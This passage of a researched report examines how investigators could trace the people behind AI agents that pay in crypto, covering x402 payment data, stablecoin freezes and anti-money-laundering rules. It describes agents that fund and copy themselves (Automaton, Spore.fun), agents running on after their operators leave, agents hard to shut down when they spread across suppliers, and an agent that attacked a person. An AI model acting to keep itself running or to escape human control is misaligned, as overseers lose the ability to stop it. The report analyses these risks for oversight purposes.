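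Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a software agent can't simply become a customer in traditional finance, because it would first have to open an account and pass identity checks. Many crypto services require neither. Gong adds that the legal principal is still a human or an institution, even when software makes the payment.

### One payment under x402

The x402 protocol lets a web service charge a program for a single request. Coinbase and Cloudflare developed it and the Linux Foundation now looks after it, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. Buyers usually pay in USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle and meant to stay worth one US dollar.

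Suppose the invented supplement agent wants to check whether a phone number is in use, and a data company charges one cent per lookup:

1. The agent sends its request to the company's server.
2. The server replies with "402 Payment Required", a long-neglected web status code, along with the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation to move one cent of USDC to that address.
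4. The agent repeats the request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
6. The server returns the result of the lookup.

The blockchain doesn't show what the agent bought. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same there as any other authorised USDC transfer. To find out who was behind the payer, an investigator would have to ask the companies involved in the payment.

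| Company | What it may know | Why that may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange that sold the operator tokens | Verified name, bank account, the address that received the tokens | The tokens may have passed through other wallets since |
| Wallet company | Customer's account and login records | An operator can create a wallet without one |
| Seller | The request, its network address, the payer's wallet address | The network address may belong to a rented server |
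| Facilitator | Wallet address, seller, amount, time | It may have no account for the payer |
| Circle | Identity of customers who buy USDC from it or redeem it | Most people get USDC elsewhere |
| Model provider, server company | Customer's account, logs, payment method | The payment method may be the same nameless wallet |

Agents can also appear in a public registry under a standard called ERC-8004, where people can declare that an agent's address is theirs. Nobody verifies these declarations, and most participants don't make one, according to Hodge's *Who’s Actually Paying?* (2026), an analysis for the blockchain tracing company TRM Labs.

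### How much of the trade is real

Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026, worth about $52.7 million. He then removed payments from addresses to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. He estimated that agents paid between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that amount, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million. Ordinary scripts probably made the rest of the payments.

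The range is wide because a script and an agent leave the same record. Hodge treated varied prices as a sign of an agent, so he may have missed agents that buy one service repeatedly at a fixed price.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied payments from September 2025 to June 2026, mainly on the Base blockchain, with a rougher count for Solana. On Base they found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. They traced where each wallet's money came from and where the recipient sent it next, then grouped wallets that appeared to belong together.

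| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: to the same wallet, or within a group that money never leaves | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: between wallets in a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: to a recipient outside any identified group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Only $187,861 of the unattributed money demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue for x402 sellers. Ling and colleagues put genuine trade between that figure and $20.3 million. Even the lower figure could include payments between related parties whose links were not found.

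Faking this activity is cheap because the facilitator pays the network's fees. Ling and colleagues calculate that all 136.7 million payments cost about $355,583 in fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Most of these payments are operators moving money among their own wallets, so the number of payments does not prove that an agent economy exists.

### What Automaton did

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, free software for an agent that would earn money and pay for its own computing. Conway Research's *Automaton* describes the project on GitHub as the first AI that can support itself financially, copy itself and improve with no human involved. The agent monitors its balance, switches to a cheaper model when money runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can start a copy of itself and fund the copy's wallet.

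The agent buys servers and model access from Conway Cloud, a related service. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) reports that customers pay Conway Cloud in stablecoins, without an account or identity check, but that its ability to operate this way on a meaningful scale was "yet to be verified".

According to the setup instructions, a person still has to install the program, name the agent, give it its first instructions, and enter a creator's wallet address. The program creates the agent's wallet during setup, but the wallet starts empty, so someone has to add money before the agent can buy anything. The software includes a command for the creator to do this. Conway Research doesn't name whoever funded the first agent's wallet. Blockworks' *Thursday links* reported that Wen's agent was paying its expenses from a wallet with a balance of 42.17 USDC, but the balance doesn't show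 whether the agent had earned the money or received it from Wen. The blockchain would show which address sent the first tokens, and if that address belonged to an exchange, the exchange could identify the account holder.

There is little evidence that these agents earn money. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, thousands of agents were already running and using up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. This doesn't show that they earned anything. One user reported on the project's GitHub page that, over 14 days, their agent completed 276 goals, such as drafting unsolicited sales proposals, but earned nothing and spent $39.26 on model access. At that rate, 42.17 USDC would last about 15 days.

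*Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article published under the name of an agent called Fortune Cat, describes more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud and a remaining balance of about $7.61. The article is weak evidence because anyone could have written it. These accounts suggest that Automaton could spend from its own wallet, as Wen claimed, but none shows that an agent covered its costs.

Other projects have gone further in separating an agent from its operator. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive the people behind them, describes Spore.fun, which launched in 2024. Spore.fun's agents hold their own wallets, create successors and issue tokens to raise money. They run in secure hardware, which can generate a private key and keep it hidden even from the person who deployed the agent.

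### If the operator walks away

An agent with money in its wallet can keep running after its operator loses interest, deletes the records or dies. Conway Research gives each agent's creator full rights to inspect its changes, but these rights are useful only if the creator uses them. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun left it running for six days after it attacked Scott Shambaugh, and the agent didn't need its own wallet to keep running.

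Abandoning an agent doesn't transfer responsibility to the software. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) cites an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, which explains that an AI wallet can't own property or bear liability under current US law. A court would have to hold a user, developer, platform or other legal person responsible. It could also seize whatever was left in the wallet, but 42 USDC would be too little to compensate most victims.

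Other companies can still stop an abandoned agent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet automates an agent's payments but doesn't make the agent independent, because whoever runs its models or servers can shut them down. Conway Cloud could shut down an Automaton agent's servers without knowing its operator's name. An agent that rents computing from several suppliers would be harder to stop, because each supplier could cut off only its own service.

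Tracing profits may also lead back to a person. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes several ways to arrange the wallets of an agent that copies itself. In one, all the copies use a wallet that the developer first funded. In another, each copy has its own wallet and shares a second one with the developer. An investigator could trace either arrangement to the developer, but if a copy keeps all its revenue, the only lead is the record of its first funding.

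Christopher reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, objected to Wen's project because it lengthens the "feedback loop between humans and AI". Christopher shares this concern but wants more such experiments in controlled settings, where people could study the risks before similar agents become common.

### What tracing can achieve

The Welcome to Video case shows how much investigators can learn from a public ledger when exchanges know their customers. The website sold videos of child sexual abuse for bitcoin between 2015 and 2018, taking in about $370,000 through some 7,300 payments of roughly $50 each on average. US authorities announced in October 2019 that police around the world had arrested 337 of its users.

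The US appeals court decision in *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020) describes how investigators found one of these users. They had the blockchain analysed to identify a group of addresses the site controlled, then subpoenaed the exchange Coinbase for information on every customer who had paid those addresses. Coinbase named Gratkowski, and agents obtained a warrant to search his house. The court ruled that they hadn't needed a warrant for the blockchain data or Coinbase's records.

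Jong Woo Son, who ran the site, also made a mistake unrelated to payments. The site's code exposed a network address that led to his home in South Korea. Tracing payments was therefore more important for finding the customers than for finding him. The case also had a priority that few cases involving harmful agents would have, so investigators in many countries were willing to follow payments of $50.

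The same method could work for x402. Ling and colleagues found three wallets that made about 27 million payments to themselves, almost all in November 2025. The wallets then stopped within two seconds of one another. Their first money came from wallets belonging to the exchanges Binance and Gate. The researchers couldn't demand the account holders' names, but a prosecutor could ask both exchanges for them.

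Denton argues that on-ramps and off-ramps, the services that exchange ordinary money for crypto tokens and back, remain chokepoints even for agents that use crypto. He expects exchanges and stablecoin issuers to become chokepoints within crypto as well. The x402 data partly support him. According to Hodge, 99.6 percent of the value was in USDC, and Ling and colleagues found that a single facilitator handled 63.5 percent of the payments on Base.

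### Freezing stablecoins

An issuer can freeze the stablecoins in a wallet without finding its owner. The program that runs USDC keeps a list of blocked addresses whose tokens can't move. Circle, which issues USDC, can add an address to the list without the wallet's private key, so a freeze would work even if an agent's key is stored in secure hardware. The owner might come forward to recover a large sum, but probably wouldn't for 42 USDC.

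The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law that President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze tokens and to obey lawful orders to do so. It also subjects them to anti-money-laundering rules. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

Issuers already use this power. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, announced in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its tokens over suspected links to crime. In January, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, 84 percent of it in stablecoins. Tether's total for all years is about 3 percent of that one year's illicit stablecoin flows. The comparison is rough because the same token can be counted more than once in the flows, and much of the 2025 total went to sanctioned organisations rather than ordinary fraudsters.

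Freezes also work poorly against an agent that makes tiny payments. The agent can create a new wallet faster than an official can write a request, and move any tokens the issuer hasn't yet frozen. A mistaken freeze would cut off a legitimate business until the issuer corrected it.

### Where the trail stops

Tracing depends on finding someone along the way who checked an identity. If a person buys tokens through a service that doesn't ask for a name, the ledger leads to that service and no further. Services that mix many people's tokens, or exchange one kind of token for another, can also make the path uncertain. Investigators sometimes follow money through them, but they may only be able to estimate how likely a connection is, not prove it.

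An agent may also never need an off-ramp. If it earns USDC and spends it on computing, the money never has to reach the operator's bank account. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* compares this cycle of income and expenses to a metabolism. But somebody in the chain of payments usually needs ordinary money. Wen wrote that he had bought more servers for Conway Cloud, which also resells access to models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Investigators could find Conway through these suppliers. If Conway had never asked the agent's operator for a name, investigators could have it cut off the agent but still wouldn't know whom to prosecute. Resellers of stolen and false model accounts create the same problem.

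Some exchanges check identities but won't comply with foreign court orders. In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized the websites and servers of Garantex, a Russian exchange already under US sanctions, and Tether froze about $28 million held there. A successor called Grinex soon took over many of its customers. The freeze hurt Garantex but didn't give investigators a dependable way to get customer records from Grinex.

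Even complete records help only someone who knows which address to look up. Anyone who sent USDC to the supplement seller would have the seller's address. Shambaugh paid MJ Rathbun nothing, so he would have had no address to look up unless the agent had published one.

### Who the customer is

*SoK* lists the operator, the model provider and the developer of the agent software as parties who might count as the customer under anti-money-laundering rules when an agent holds the wallet. According to the survey, criminals could exploit this uncertainty by passing money through a chain of agents to hide its real owner.

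"Following the Money to Identify the People Behind Harmful AI Agents" relies on international guidance from the Financial Action Task Force. The company that runs the infrastructure for agents' wallets would be the regulated business, and the agent's operator would be its customer. The company would monitor payments and report suspicious ones. The agent would count only as an automated process, because no country licenses AI agents as financial institutions.

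This division works when a company holds tokens or transfers them for its customers. It works less well when operators create their own wallets, because the international definition covers businesses that act for others. A facilitator may also fall outside that definition, since it passes on a signed payment without holding the money. The company that handles most x402 payments on Base may therefore have no duty to identify the payers.

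The survey also suggests that agents making large-scale payments could be unregistered money services businesses under US law. That could apply to an agent that forwards other people's money. But the US Treasury has said since 2013 that someone who uses crypto to buy things for themselves is a user and doesn't have to register. An agent that spends its operator's tokens on phone lookups would probably count as a user.

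The reporting thresholds would rarely catch such an agent either. The survey cites US reports on cash transactions above $10,000, which don't cover stablecoins, and on suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. The second threshold is generally $2,000 for companies that transmit money, but reaching it would still take about 6,200 average x402 payments on Base. Splitting payments to avoid a report can be a crime, but an agent that buys thousands of one-cent lookups may just be paying the normal price. Because these payments fall below almost every value threshold, Hodge recommends monitoring their number rather than their value.
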